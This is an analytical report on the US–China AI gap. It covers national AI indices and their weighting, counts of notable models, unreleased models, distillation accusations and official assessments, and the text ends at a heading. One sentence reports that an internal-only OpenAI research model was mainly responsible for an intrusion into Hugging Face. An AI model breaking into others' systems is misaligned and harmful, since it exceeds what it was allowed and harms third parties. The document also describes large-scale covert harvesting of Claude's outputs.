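Stanford University's Global AI Vibrancy Tool covers 36 countries. Four senior members of its team each proposed weights, and the tool uses the median. They considered education and responsible AI important but gave them low weights because the data were poor. *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool 2025* (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, 2025) extended the data to 2024. According to AI Spectrum India, that release also cut the number of scored indicators from 42 to 23 and merged education and diversity into a new talent pillar.

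The British news company Tortoise Media began the Global AI Index in 2019. Its 2024 edition ranked 83 countries on 122 indicators. The 2025 edition, published with The Observer, again ranked the United States first and China second, according to Comland's *Global AI Index 2025*. That edition uses 108 indicators from 24 sources (Quantum Zeitgeist's *New Global AI Ranking Places Britain 4th Place*).

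The index from Harvard's Belfer Center covers 25 countries and five technologies. AI makes up 25 percent of the overall index, less than semiconductors at 35 percent. *Quantifying the AI Gap* (Li and Yin, 2025) presents the fourth index, which is designed to compare Chinese regions as well as the two countries.

| Index | Pillars |
|---|---|
| Global AI Vibrancy Tool (2024 release) | Research and development 29%, economy 23%, infrastructure 17%, policy and governance 11%, responsible AI 6%, education 6%, public opinion 6%, diversity 3% |
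| Global AI Index | Implementation (talent, infrastructure, operating environment), innovation (research, development), investment (government strategy, commercial ecosystem) |
| Belfer Center, AI only | Economic resources 20%, human capital 20%, algorithms 15%, computing power 15%, data 15%, accuracy of top models 10%, international role 2.5%, regulation 2.5% |
| Li and Yin | Research and development 20%, industry and economy 20%, technical performance 15%, education and talent 15%, AI for science 10%, policy and governance 10%, social impact 10% |

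Outlook Business' *India Ranks Third Globally in Most Vibrant AI Hub* gives Stanford's latest scores, and Neodata Group's *The Global AI Index 2024* gives those for the Global AI Index.

| Index | Year of the data | United States | China | China as a share of the US score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global AI Vibrancy Tool, 2024 release | 2023 | 70.06 | 40.17 | 57% |
| Global AI Vibrancy Tool, 2025 release | 2024 | 78.60 | 36.95 | 47% |
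| Global AI Index, 2024 edition | Latest available, none before 2019 | 100 | 53 | 53% |
| Belfer Center, AI only | Mostly 2023 | First | Roughly tied with Europe | – |
| Li and Yin | Mostly 2023 and 2024 | 68.1 | 59.4 | 87% |

The Belfer Center's report shows its AI scores in a chart but does not print the numbers. Across all five technologies, Europe's total score is about half of America's and two-thirds of China's, so China's must be about three-quarters of America's.

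### Why they agree on the order

In the invented example, each country led on one indicator. In Stanford's 2024 release, the United States came first on all three sub-indices, so no weighting of them could put China first. The United States led China by 79 to 53 on innovation and by 59 to 27 on economic competitiveness.

The indices also share much of their data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if their sources were independent. Stanford and the Belfer Center both use the TOP500 list of supercomputers. The Belfer Center takes its algorithm and regulation figures largely from Stanford's annual AI Index report, and Li and Yin cite editions of that report for patents, investment, models and robots.

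An index that measures something different can reverse the order of the United States and China. Fierce Network's *The FNTV 2026 Global AI Economy Index* (2026) tries to identify who is building the strongest AI economy, with AI at work in factories, ports and hospitals. It puts China first with 96 points, Sweden third and the United States tenth. It is an opinion piece in a trade publication, so its ranking is weak evidence about the two economies, but it shows how much the result depends on what an index is designed to measure.

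### Why they disagree on the distance

Tortoise evidently rescales the totals in its Global AI Index so that the leading country scores 100. The United States scored 100, but Saudi Arabia ranked ahead of it on government strategy, according to Arab News' *Saudi Arabia maintains lead in AI government strategy* (2024), so a plain weighted average would have been below 100. Rescaling Stanford's scores the same way would give China 57 for 2023 and 47 for 2024, so the two indices are closer than their published scores suggest.

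The fall from 57 to 47 is poor evidence that China lost ground, because Stanford redesigned the index between the two releases. In the first release, Britain ranked third and India fourth for 2023. In the second, they ranked sixth and seventh for the same year, according to India Weekly. If the new indicators and revised data could move Britain three places, they could also have changed the gap between the United States and China.

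Li and Yin's much smaller gap probably comes partly from scaling. They score each indicator between fixed upper and lower limits, called anchors, instead of between the highest and lowest countries. If the anchors for private investment were zero and $10 billion, for example, China would score 78 instead of 12 on the 2023 figures, and the United States would still score 100. Li and Yin don't list their anchors, so readers can't check how much difference they make. On industry and the economy, they give China about three-quarters of the American score, even though they report that American private investment was nearly 12 times as large. On Stanford's economic sub-index, China gets less than half of the American score.

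Fixed anchors keep scores comparable from year to year, provided that the designers choose sensible limits and don't have to keep raising them. With min-max scaling, China's score can fall just because the United States moves further ahead, even if Chinese investment is growing.

The percentages in the table can't be converted into a lag in months, and a score half as high doesn't mean a country's models are half as good. Stanford HAI found that the gap in model performance has nearly closed, but its latest index gives China less than half the American score. These results are compatible because the index measures how much AI activity a country has, and model performance is only a small part of that.

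### Counts of notable models

Many comparisons count the "notable" models listed by Epoch AI. Epoch's staff include a model if, for example, it advanced the state of the art, attracted many citations or came into wide use. The figures for 2025 come from Stanford HAI.

| Year of release | United States | China | American models per Chinese model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 61 | 15 | 4.1 |
| 2024 | 40 | 15 | 2.7 |
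| 2025 | 50 | 30 | 1.7 |

The American count fell by a third in 2024, even though American models improved greatly that year. The best model in the world counts the same as one that barely made the list. Counting also favors companies that release many models over those that concentrate on one. The curators may miss models that developers describe only in Chinese. Fattorini and colleagues acknowledge a similar bias toward English-language sources in their separate count of foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other products are built on.

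The counts of notable models also show how quickly an index goes out of date. The Belfer Center gives its algorithm pillar 15 percent of the AI score and measures it by the number of notable models in 2023. If the lowest country had none, China would score 25 out of 100 on this pillar, which would add 3.7 points to its total. With the 2025 counts, it would score 60, which would add 9 points. Updating this one indicator would cut the American lead by more than five points.

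Stanford's latest data are from 2024, before DeepSeek released R1. Stanford HAI plans to update the tool by the end of 2026.

### What raises a country's score

An indicator's effective weight in an index is its weight within its pillar multiplied by the pillar's weight. Some of these effective weights are surprising in the 2024 release of Stanford's tool.

| Indicator | Share of the total score |
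|---|---|
| Exports of semiconductor parts | 4.6% |
| Having a national AI strategy | 4.4% |
| AI laws passed | 4.4% |
| Internet speed | 3.7% |
| Notable models | 3.7% |
| Private AI investment | 3.6% |

Internet speed counted as much toward the score as notable models. Publishing a national strategy counted for more than either, though almost any government can write one. The number of laws is no better a sign of strength, because a law that restricts AI raises the score as much as one that funds it. Counting laws may also favor the United States, because China often regulates AI through ministry rules rather than laws, as it did for generative AI in 2023.

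The Belfer Center gives policy little weight, but even a lightly weighted pillar can supply a sizable share of a weak country's score. Its report gives the example of an invented country that scores poorly on everything except international engagement, such as attending AI summits and signing safety guidelines. That pillar has a weight of 2.5 percent but supplies 1.35 of the country's 6.1 points.

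Policy matters much more in Li and Yin's comparison, where it has a weight of 10 percent but accounts for 3.6 points of the 8.7-point American lead. They score it partly by counting national and provincial policy documents and partly with components of another composite, the *Government AI Readiness Index* (2026) from the consultancy Oxford Insights. Oxford Insights changed the index's central question for the 2025 edition. If Li and Yin adopt that edition, their policy scores could change even if neither government changes its policies.

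Double counting can change a ranking too. In the invented example, country A scores 80 and country B scores 70 when the indicators have equal weights. Suppose citations become a third indicator, and each country scores the same on citations as on publications. If all three indicators have equal weights, A falls to 73 and B rises to 80, although the new indicator repeats what publications already measured. Stanford's 2024 release has four indicators for AI papers and their citations, which together make up about 12 percent of the total. Another two, the number of supercomputers and their combined speed, come from the same list.

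Rosenbach and colleagues found that many of their indicators rise with GDP per capita. They argue that this reflects a real connection between wealth and technological power. They may be right, but the closer the connection, the less the index adds to what GDP per capita already shows.

Indices also count both inputs and the outcomes they produce. Investment pays for chips, and developers use the chips to train models, so one large investment can raise a country's score in three pillars. Efficiency does not add to the score, so China would have scored higher if its developers had used more of investors' money to build the same models.

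Totals and rates give very different results. Per person, Luxembourg ranked first in Stanford's 2023 data with 46.8 points, and the United States was third with 27.3. Stanford's main index mostly uses totals but includes some rates, such as the share of LinkedIn members with AI skills. As a result, Luxembourg scored 26.3 on economic competitiveness, almost level with China's 27.1. The Global AI Index also mixes the two, according to SecurityInformed (2024). Totals are better for comparing national power, because a large country can put more people and chips into one project, while rates are better for judging how well a country uses what it has.

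Li and Yin's regional results also show the effect of size. East China, which includes Shanghai, has the highest score of the seven Chinese regions at 40.0, far below the national score of 59.4. An average of the regions could not exceed the highest regional score, so the national score must depend partly on totals, which shrink when a country is divided into regions.

Some indicators measure something other than what their labels suggest. The Belfer Center uses publications to represent human capital, and internet users and broadband connections to represent data. China leads on both pillars. Its large online population generates a lot of data, but the amount that developers can use for training also depends on quality, language and the law. The Belfer Center acknowledges that publications are an imperfect measure of talent and that supercomputer rankings miss much of the computing used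 for AI.

### Testing the weights

The main defense of composite indices is that they put scattered data in one place and make the authors' judgments visible. Someone who thinks talent matters more than investment can change the weights and see how the results change. Stanford's tool has sliders that run from 0 to 10, and the Belfer Center's dashboard also lets users choose their own weights.

The published tests mostly support the order of the top two countries. Besides the sub-indices and the per-person ranking, Fattorini and colleagues compare the distances between countries. In 2023, the United States led China by 30 points, but only 9 points separated third place from tenth, so small changes in the weights could easily reorder the countries below China. They also suggest letting users test different ways of filling in missing data, which the sliders don't allow.

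Li and Yin report no such tests, but their figures for each dimension make some possible. Without policy and governance, the American lead shrinks from 8.7 points to less than 6. China leads only on social impact, which is measured partly from surveys of AI use and from social media and news data. It scores 7.0 out of a possible 10 points there, and the United States scores 4.1. China would draw level overall if social impact counted for about 31 percent of the index instead of 10 and the other six dimensions kept their relative weights. A government that cares mainly about adoption might accept that weight, but one that wants to know which country has the best models would give social impact little or no weight.

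## What each side can see of the other's progress

Test scores, download counts and national indices cover only the models that outsiders know about. The most capable model in either country may be unreleased, and that model matters most for speeding up AI research or breaking into networks. Claude Mythos Preview shows how much counting unreleased models can change the estimated lag between the two countries, because Anthropic published the date when its staff began using the model.

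### The dates of Claude Mythos Preview

According to Anthropic's system card, a report on the model's abilities and risks, staff began using an early version on February 24, 2026. The company expected the model to be so strong that it spent 24 hours checking its behavior before allowing wide internal use, which it had not done for any earlier model. Anthropic announced the model on April 7, the date on its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), and gave access only to a few partners for defensive security work.

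An analyst comparing the two countries in March would have used Claude Opus 4.6 as Anthropic's best model, although the company's staff were already using a significantly more capable one. Later estimates also depend on the date chosen. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August. In September, Anthropic warned that the model rivaled Mythos at hacking (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

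| Starting point | GLM-5.3's lag in hacking |
|---|---|
| Internal use of Mythos Preview, February 24 | About five and a half months |
| Announcement of Mythos Preview, April 7 | About four months |
| General release of Mythos Preview | None, because Anthropic didn't release it to the public |

An analyst who counts only models on general sale would have to use a later model than Mythos Preview. Claude Fable 5 was on sale by July 1. If it was as good at hacking as Mythos Preview, the lag counted from that date would be only five or six weeks.

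Starting from February 24 is also unfair to Z.ai, because it compares Anthropic's internal date with Z.ai's release date. A consistent comparison would be

lag between internal models = lag between releases + leader's delay − follower's delay,

where each delay is the time from first internal use to release or announcement. Anthropic's delay was six weeks, or about 1.4 months. If Z.ai used GLM-5.3 internally for two weeks before releasing it, the internal lag was about 4.9 months. If Z.ai waited three months, the lag was about 2.4 months. Z.ai's delay isn't known. The early version of Mythos Preview may also have been weaker than the one Anthropic announced, which would make Anthropic's true delay shorter.

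Other American companies have unreleased models too. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes a "highly capable, internal-only research model" that was mainly responsible for an intrusion into Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. Such a report shows that the model exists, but it can't replace test scores.

Chinese analysts face the same problem in judging American progress. They could read Anthropic's description of Mythos Preview but couldn't test the model. But some of its effects were visible from outside. According to Anthropic's *2028* (2026), Firefox developers with access to the model fixed more security bugs in April than in all of 2025.

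### Unreleased Chinese models

Much less is known about unreleased Chinese models. Carlos Perez, director of security intelligence at the American company TrustedSec, told The Cipher Brief that China operates models that aren't publicly available, so the real gap could be smaller or larger than public comparisons suggest. He did not name any of these models or give scores for them.

Moonshot used an early version of Kimi K3 for its own engineering, which shows that Chinese developers also have better models internally than the public does, at least for a time. Developers that are behind have a reason to release their models quickly, because a model attracts the most customers while it is close to the frontier. But a developer working for the military or a security agency might never release its model.

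American companies can see some Chinese development through requests to their own models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) says the company detected the Chinese developer MiniMax collecting Claude's answers before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its requests to the new model within 24 hours.

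Chinese companies' collection of Claude's answers is weak evidence against a large hidden Chinese lead, because a company with a much better model of its own would have less reason to collect them. A secret model far beyond the public ones would probably also need a large share of China's scarce chips. Neither argument rules out a specialized model that is very good at one task, such as finding security flaws.

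### Traces that outsiders can check

Analysts can look for indirect signs of what a developer is doing, but each has a serious limitation.

| Trace | What it can show | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Size, design and test performance | Available only after release |
| Technical papers | Methods and sometimes chip hours | The developer chooses what to disclose |
| Chip orders | The possible size of future clusters | Approved chips may never arrive |
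| Satellite images and power data | Whether a data center is running and roughly how large it is | They don't show which model is being trained |
| Job advertisements | The skills a company wants | They show plans, not results |
| Prices | A rough idea of running costs | A company may sell at a loss or a large profit |
| Service speed | A limit on the model's active size | The number of chips is usually unknown |
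| Securities filings | Revenue, losses and research spending | They appear months later and rarely describe unreleased models |
| Leaks and court cases | Facts that companies wanted to keep private | They cover only what came to light, and allegations may be false |

Published weights are the most reliable evidence because anyone with enough chips can test them, but they don't show how much computing power the developer used or where its training data came from. Papers can fill some of these gaps, though they sometimes appear long after the model does. DeepSeek, for example, published R1's chip hours eight months after it released the model.

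Service speed is a less reliable guide to a model's number of active parameters than it may seem. Chips read those parameters for every token. An Nvidia H20 reads 4 terabytes a second, so at 50 tokens a second it can read at most 80 gigabytes per token, or about 80 billion parameters stored at one byte each. If the company divides the model among eight H20s, the limit rises to 640 billion. Some systems also draft several tokens at once, which raises it further.

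Moonshot stopped accepting new users after K3's launch because it lacked computing power, which is better evidence about its chips than the price it charged. Z.ai and MiniMax, two Chinese developers listed in Hong Kong, publish accounts that are more trustworthy than launch announcements because investors can punish false statements in them. But an expense for computing services doesn't show how much went to training and how much to serving customers.

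Court cases have provided some of the best evidence of chip smuggling but little evidence of model quality. Even a conviction in the Supermicro case wouldn't show which models the diverted chips trained.

Intelligence agencies may also have human sources and intercepted messages, but the public usually sees their conclusions without the evidence. Companies may not know much more than the public. Matthew Wein, a former adviser to the US Department of Homeland Security, told The Cipher Brief that a national strategy would help the private sector understand how the government assesses China's capabilities.

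### Reasons to mislead

A developer that wants investors has a reason to make its models look better than they are. The closest documented examples are the results Z.ai published for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek published for V4 Pro, which made the models look stronger than CAISI's tests did. Neither case shows that the company set out to deceive investors. DeepSeek acknowledged a lag of roughly three to six months when it released V4, according to The Cipher Brief, even though its test results implied a lag of only two months.

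A Chinese developer might also understate its abilities or its chips to avoid American controls. SemiAnalysis suspected DeepSeek of this over R1, but the chip hours DeepSeek later published did little to support the suspicion. There is no documented case of a Chinese developer making a model look weaker to avoid controls.

Governments can gain from exaggerating a rival's strength. In the late 1950s, the US Air Force, which wanted more missiles, gave some of the highest estimates of the future Soviet missile force. Satellite photographs in 1961 showed that the Soviet Union had very few long-range missiles. The Air Force may have believed its estimates, so this case doesn't prove deliberate exaggeration. There is no documented case of the US government knowingly exaggerating Chinese AI to win funding.

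A government may also play down its dependence on a rival. According to Anthropic, Chinese officials and state media suggest that chip controls are futile, while executives call the shortage of American chips a major constraint. One executive at a Chinese cloud company described the effect of supplying those chips as "huge, really huge." Anthropic suspects that the officials want to influence American policy. But the executives want to buy chips, so they also have a reason to emphasize the shortage.

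Anthropic argues that American models are at least several months ahead and that stricter policy could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months. It attributes much of China's progress to smuggled chips, computing power rented abroad and copying from American models. If that is right, the short measured lag doesn't show that chip controls have failed. Independent evidence is more important here because Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and supports tighter controls.

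### The distillation accusations

American officials have accused Chinese developers of unauthorized distillation since at least January 2025. That month David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, said there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had learned from OpenAI's models (Wildeford, *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*). In February 2026, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all said that Chinese companies were harvesting their models' outputs (Uren, 2026).

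Anthropic has published the most detailed figures. An exchange here is one request to Claude and its answer. The first Alibaba figure comes from CyberScoop, with dates from Uren. The second comes from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026).

| Developer | Period | Exchanges with Claude, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Up to February 2026 | Over 150,000 |
| Moonshot | Up to February 2026 | Over 3.4 million |
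| MiniMax | Up to February 2026 | Over 13 million |
| Alibaba | April 22–June 5, 2026 | 28.8 million |
| Alibaba | May–July 2026 | Over 151 million |

The two Alibaba figures overlap but are compatible. If the earlier count was complete, at least 122 million exchanges took place after June 5, or about 2.2 million a day, which is below the peak of nearly 3 million a day that Anthropic reported. Anthropic also said that Alibaba had used the answers to help train three generations of Qwen models.

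In its February report, Anthropic said it had identified the companies from network addresses, information attached to requests and, in some cases, matching observations by other companies. It traced some accounts to specific DeepSeek researchers and matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. This evidence is more specific than a similarity between models' answers, but outsiders can't check it because Anthropic holds the underlying records.

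Other accusations came with less evidence. On July 22, Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science and technology adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5 on a large scale, but he presented no evidence that the outputs had been used in Kimi K3 (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). On September 30, OpenAI said that people working on behalf of Moonshot were behind a "core cluster" of an attempt to extract its models' reasoning. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, found no technical evidence for that attribution in OpenAI's announcement, and the company declined to provide more information for security reasons.

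Three American agencies claimed more broadly in a joint advisory on September 8 that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, MeriTalk reported. The agencies called distillation "the core" of the companies' development strategy, according to CyberScoop.

The number of tokens or exchanges a company collected isn't enough to establish how much its model improved. Ten billion tokens would be less than 0.1 percent of the text DeepSeek used to train V3, but a small amount of carefully chosen material can matter a great deal late in training. DeepSeek improved several smaller models with about 800,000 examples, fewer than the number of exchanges Anthropic attributes to Moonshot.

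### The Chinese replies

China's commerce ministry called US accusations against Chinese AI firms groundless. It described distillation as a common and neutral technique and said that some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models (Xinhua, *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms*, 2026). The foreign ministry dismissed the US distillation advisory as "unfounded accusations and smears" (Stan, *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*, 2026).

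The commerce ministry has a point about distillation. Anthropic calls it a legitimate training method and, according to its system card, trained Mythos Preview partly on material generated by other models. Anthropic objects to covert, large-scale collection without permission. Some researchers argued in July that model outputs aren't copyrighted, but neither that argument nor the claim that distillation is common shows how much of a Chinese model's score comes from American work.

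Moonshot employee Randy Xian gave a more specific reply. He said that Fable 5 went public on July 1 and K3 launched on July 15, so Moonshot would have had to train a frontier model in 15 days (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). This is a good argument against Moonshot having built K3 from the beginning on Fable's answers, but it doesn't rule out using them in the last stage of training. According to Anthropic, MiniMax switched to a new Claude model within a day, which shows how quickly a developer can change the model it draws on.

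Moonshot may also have had more than 15 days. Anthropic had shut down its two strongest models for 18 days from June 12. If Fable 5 was one of them, customers had used it before July 1. K3 could have learned from older Claude models too. Anthropic later reported one distillation case involving a Fable-class model, which makes Kratsios's charge more plausible but doesn't prove it.

### What a score says about independent ability

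A test score measures what a model can do, regardless of how it learned. How it learned may hardly matter to a company choosing a model or a government worried about hacking. It matters much more for forecasting, because a developer that relies on copying American models may fall further behind if it loses access to them.

In an April memo, Kratsios said that distillation let foreign developers release models that appeared to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). He also said in the memo that such models don't reproduce the full capabilities of the originals, according to Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). If he is right, Chinese models should do worse on unfamiliar tests than on well-known ones. The threshold study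 found a longer lag on private benchmarks, but contamination or tuning for public tests could also explain that.

The best way to measure the effect of training on American models' outputs would be to train the same model with and without them and compare the results. Only a developer could run this experiment on its own flagship model, and it would be expensive. Without it, subtracting a fixed number of points from a Chinese model's score would be arbitrary.

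Copying can also affect test results. Anthropic says that Moonshot used Claude to answer some requests meant for Kimi and collected the exchanges for training. If so, a tester using Moonshot's service could have unknowingly scored Claude. CAISI avoids this problem by running the weights itself, but testers can't do that with closed Chinese models.

About four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Z.ai had a model, GLM-5.3, with comparable hacking skills. Z.ai probably didn't copy those skills directly from Mythos, because neither Mythos Preview nor its successor, Mythos 5, is available to the public, and Anthropic has seen no attempt to distill either. Z.ai may still have benefited from other American models, since Anthropic's own experiments suggest that copying general reasoning can improve a model's hacking skills even when the collected answers contain little about hacking.

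## Assessments by governments, commissions and research institutes

Governments, commissions and research institutes that assess the overall balance between the two countries have to judge how much a chip shortage, a lead in downloads or a copied skill matters. Most recent American and Chinese assessments put the United States ahead in models and chips. They differ more on how much that lead matters, often because they assume different goals.

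### How net assessment differs from ranking

A net assessment compares two rivals by weighing the strengths, weaknesses and trends on both sides together. Andrew Marshall, who ran the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment from 1973 to 2015, shaped the method during the Cold War. He supported building American bombers partly because the Soviet Union would spend heavily on air defenses to protect its very long borders, an effect that a ranking of Soviet and American bombers would not have shown.

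Critical minerals are a similar case in AI. China dominates the supply of many minerals used in AI chips, and it restricted exports of some in 2025. JPMorganChase thinks Washington has been reluctant to retaliate because it still depends on Chinese minerals. An index would add points to the United States' score for chips and to China's for minerals. In a net assessment, analysts ask whether China's control of minerals limits how far the United States can use its control of chips.

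The analyst also has to say what each side is trying to achieve. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) considers the goal of having American companies slow down together and spend more time on safety. The relevant measure is then how the gap would change during the slowdown, which depends on how much of China's progress comes from American sources, such as distillation and smuggled chips. Suppose China is three months behind and American developers stop advancing. Chinese developers would catch up in three months if they could keep up the frontier's earlier pace on their own, but would need six if half of that pace depended on new American models.

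### Six American assessments

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created in 2018, warned in its final report that the United States was not prepared to compete in the AI era. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which also reports to Congress, was more concerned with artificial general intelligence (AGI). In November 2024, it recommended a program modeled on the Manhattan Project to develop AGI first.

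The US intelligence agencies' 2025 annual threat assessment covers China's AI strategy. *Measuring the US-China AI Gap* (2025), by the security company Recorded Future, is broader and examines funding, regulation, talent, diffusion, models and computing power. The table also includes the 2026 assessments by Chan and JPMorganChase.

| Assessment | Main concern | Conclusion | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
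| National Security Commission on AI, 2021 | National security and technological leadership | China could overtake the United States within a decade | Conditional on trends not changing |
| US-China Commission, 2024 | Being first to AGI | Congress should fund a national program | No probability given |
| US intelligence agencies, 2025 | China's intentions | China has a strategy to become the most influential AI power by 2030 | "Almost certainly" |
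| Recorded Future, 2025 | Six pillars of national strength | China won't sustainably surpass the United States by 2030 | "Unlikely" that it will |
| Chan, 2026 | Models, efficiency, adoption, physical uses and chips | Chinese models are several months or more behind, but China is running other races | No probability given |
| JPMorganChase, 2026 | Seven dimensions and their trends | The American lead is meaningful but fragile | Qualitative judgment |

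The intelligence agencies' judgment is compatible with Recorded Future's, because the agencies assessed what China wants and Recorded Future assessed whether it will succeed. Under US intelligence standards, "almost certainly" means a probability of at least 95 percent, and "unlikely" means 20 to 45 percent. If Recorded Future uses "unlikely" in the same way, it gives China at least a one-in-five chance of pulling ahead by 2030.

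Recorded Future has low confidence in its estimate that China's central government spends several billion dollars a year on AI research, because Chinese budgets reveal little. It puts investment by Chinese guidance funds at about $16 billion a year, under a broad definition of AI. American federal spending on civilian AI and information technology research was about $7.3 billion in the 2025 budget. These figures cover different activities, so they are only weak evidence that China leads in government-led funding.

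American officials also sometimes express much less confidence than "almost certainly" implies. In a September 2026 advisory on distillation, three US agencies said Chinese companies had possibly acted with their government's knowledge, according to *美国情报机构及FBI称中国6家AI公司蒸馏* (2026), a report by the Chinese business news site Caixin (财新网).

Recorded Future believes diffusion will very likely decide which country benefits most from AI, but it can't tell which country leads in diffusion. This weakens its forecast that the United States will stay ahead, which rests largely on pillars it considers less decisive, such as private investment and computing power. Its estimate that Chinese models were three to six months behind also relied partly on chess-style ratings, which can hide large differences on difficult tasks.

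JPMorganChase scores the current advantage and the medium-term trend separately, which makes its assessment more useful than a simple ranking. It says China is gaining ground in the areas where progress is hardest to reverse. This is convincing for power plants and factories, which take years to build, but less so for open-weight models, because developers moved from Meta's models to Alibaba's within about 18 months and could move again.

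### Disagreements about evidence

Some of the disagreements are about facts. JPMorganChase reports that the United States has 53.7 gigawatts of data center capacity and China has 31.9, a ratio of 1.7 to one. The estimates of AI chips imply a ratio of about seven to one. The ratios probably differ mostly because the figures cover different things, since many data centers contain ordinary servers, and a gigawatt of older chips does far less AI work than a gigawatt of new ones. The chip estimates are better evidence for judging frontier models.

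JPMorganChase also believes that benchmarks exaggerate the American lead in models, because results at work depend heavily on prompts, tools and industry knowledge. It illustrates the closing gap with a chart from CAISI, which had judged DeepSeek V4 Pro to be about eight months behind. The bank may be right about routine office work, but Kimi K3's poor results on full cyberattacks suggest that common benchmarks can also understate the American lead on long, difficult tasks. Companies could help settle the question by giving the same real projects to models from both countries.

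Experts also disagree about the long-term effect of chip controls. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called them the only means the US government has to slow China down. Chan agrees that they have slowed Chinese developers but thinks they may speed up the growth of China's own chip industry. He notes that Chinese companies supplied 41 percent of China's AI chip market in 2025, while Nvidia held at least 90 percent of that market before 2023.

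That shift is weaker evidence than it appears, because controls on Nvidia would raise Chinese companies' market share even if their chips didn't improve. Production figures would be a better test. Chan cites a plan to increase output of advanced chips from 20,000 to 100,000 wafers a year within one to two years. Even five times Huawei's 2026 output of compute would be less than a fifth of Nvidia's expected output that year.

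### Disagreements about the goal

The US-China Commission and Chan could agree on every measurement and still recommend different policies, because they disagree about the goal of the competition. The commission thinks the goal is AGI, so the best model and the largest supply of chips matter most. Chan thinks Beijing cares more about putting AI to use, and he compares its chip program, rather than any pursuit of AGI, to the Manhattan Project.

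The commission's goal could still be right even if Chan's account of Beijing's priorities is accurate. If AGI brought a decisive military advantage, the first country to build it would gain that advantage whether or not the other had been racing. Chinese companies may also have different aims from their government. Chan acknowledges that DeepSeek and Alibaba talk about building AGI.

His comparison of robotics shows that which country leads can depend on the goal, even within one industry. The United States is ahead if the aim is to build the most capable robot, since American companies such as Waymo and Physical Intelligence lead in self-driving cars and in models for controlling robots. China has the advantage if the aim is to produce robots in large numbers. The Chinese company Unitree made more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025, and its suppliers could help it make many more.

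### Assessments from Chinese institutions

Chinese official statistics can show a smaller gap between the countries than American estimates do. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry, has published figures that put each country at roughly a third of the world's computing power, with the United States slightly ahead. CAICT counts general-purpose servers and supercomputers as well as AI chips, so its figures are compatible with a large American lead in AI chips and are a poor guide to which country can train the largest models.

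Chinese university researchers have been more pessimistic. In January 2022, Peking University's Institute of International and Strategic Studies published 《技术领域的中美战略竞争：分析与展望》, a study of technological competition with the United States that covered AI. The study concluded that separating the two countries' technology industries would hurt both, but China more. It disappeared from the institute's website within days, so published Chinese assessments may be more optimistic on average than the views of Chinese experts.

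In October 2026, Chinese media reported that the gap had fallen to 3 percent, which China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) called the lowest on record. The figure came from Robert Lea, an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence, according to 凤凰网's *最新报告：美国对华AI领先优势降至3%，历史最低* (2026). Lea put the gap at 15 percent earlier in the year, 9 percent in May, and 3 percent after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September.

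The 3 percent matches the gap on LiveBench, a set of reasoning, coding and other tests, where DeepSeek's model scored 81.1 and the best Anthropic model scored 83.4. DeepSeek's model fell short of 100 by 14 percent more than Anthropic's did. Lea warned that rankings change and that Chinese AI companies might not make a profit until 2030.

### What Chinese laboratory leaders say

Chinese AI developers often describe a larger gap. In a July 2024 interview with the Chinese publication 暗涌 (Waves), DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, estimated that the best Chinese developers needed about four times as much computing power as the world's best to get the same result. He attributed half of this disadvantage to model design and training methods and half to less efficient use of data. If effective compute grows 12-fold a year, a fourfold disadvantage equals a lag of about seven months. Liang also said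 the ban on advanced chips was a bigger problem for DeepSeek than money.

*DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng says China trails US AI* (Li, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Liang put China six to 18 months behind the United States and blamed limited computing power rather than a lack of talent. At the time, Kimi K3 appeared to be only about three months behind on one broad index. Liang may have been thinking of harder tasks, unreleased American models, or how long China would need to catch up.

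Other Chinese researchers have also been cautious. At a conference in Beijing in January 2026, Lin Junyang, then the technical leader of Alibaba's Qwen team, put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the leading American ones within three to five years at 20 percent or less. Tang Jie, who founded the company now called Z.ai, said there that the gap might be widening. Both worked for companies that wanted customers to think well of their models, which makes their admissions more credible. But Chinese developers also want more chips and government support, which gives them a reason to emphasize the chip shortage.

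More recently, they have warned that a shortage would delay releases. Moonshot expects the time between its major models to grow from six months to 12 or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Suppose each new model comes out three months behind the frontier and falls another month behind every month until the next release. Moonshot would then be six months behind on average if it released a model every six months, and nine months behind if it released one every 12. The national lag would grow less if other Chinese companies released strong models in between.

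The Business Times also reported that Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters, in November. Z.ai delayed the release partly because American safeguards against distillation had improved, and the new US rule on overseas computing could push it into 2027. Z.ai instead released GLM-5.4, a 750-billion-parameter model that it says performs as well as models several times larger. If independent tests confirm that, the delay to GLM-5.5 will matter less.

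### The estimate of up to nine months

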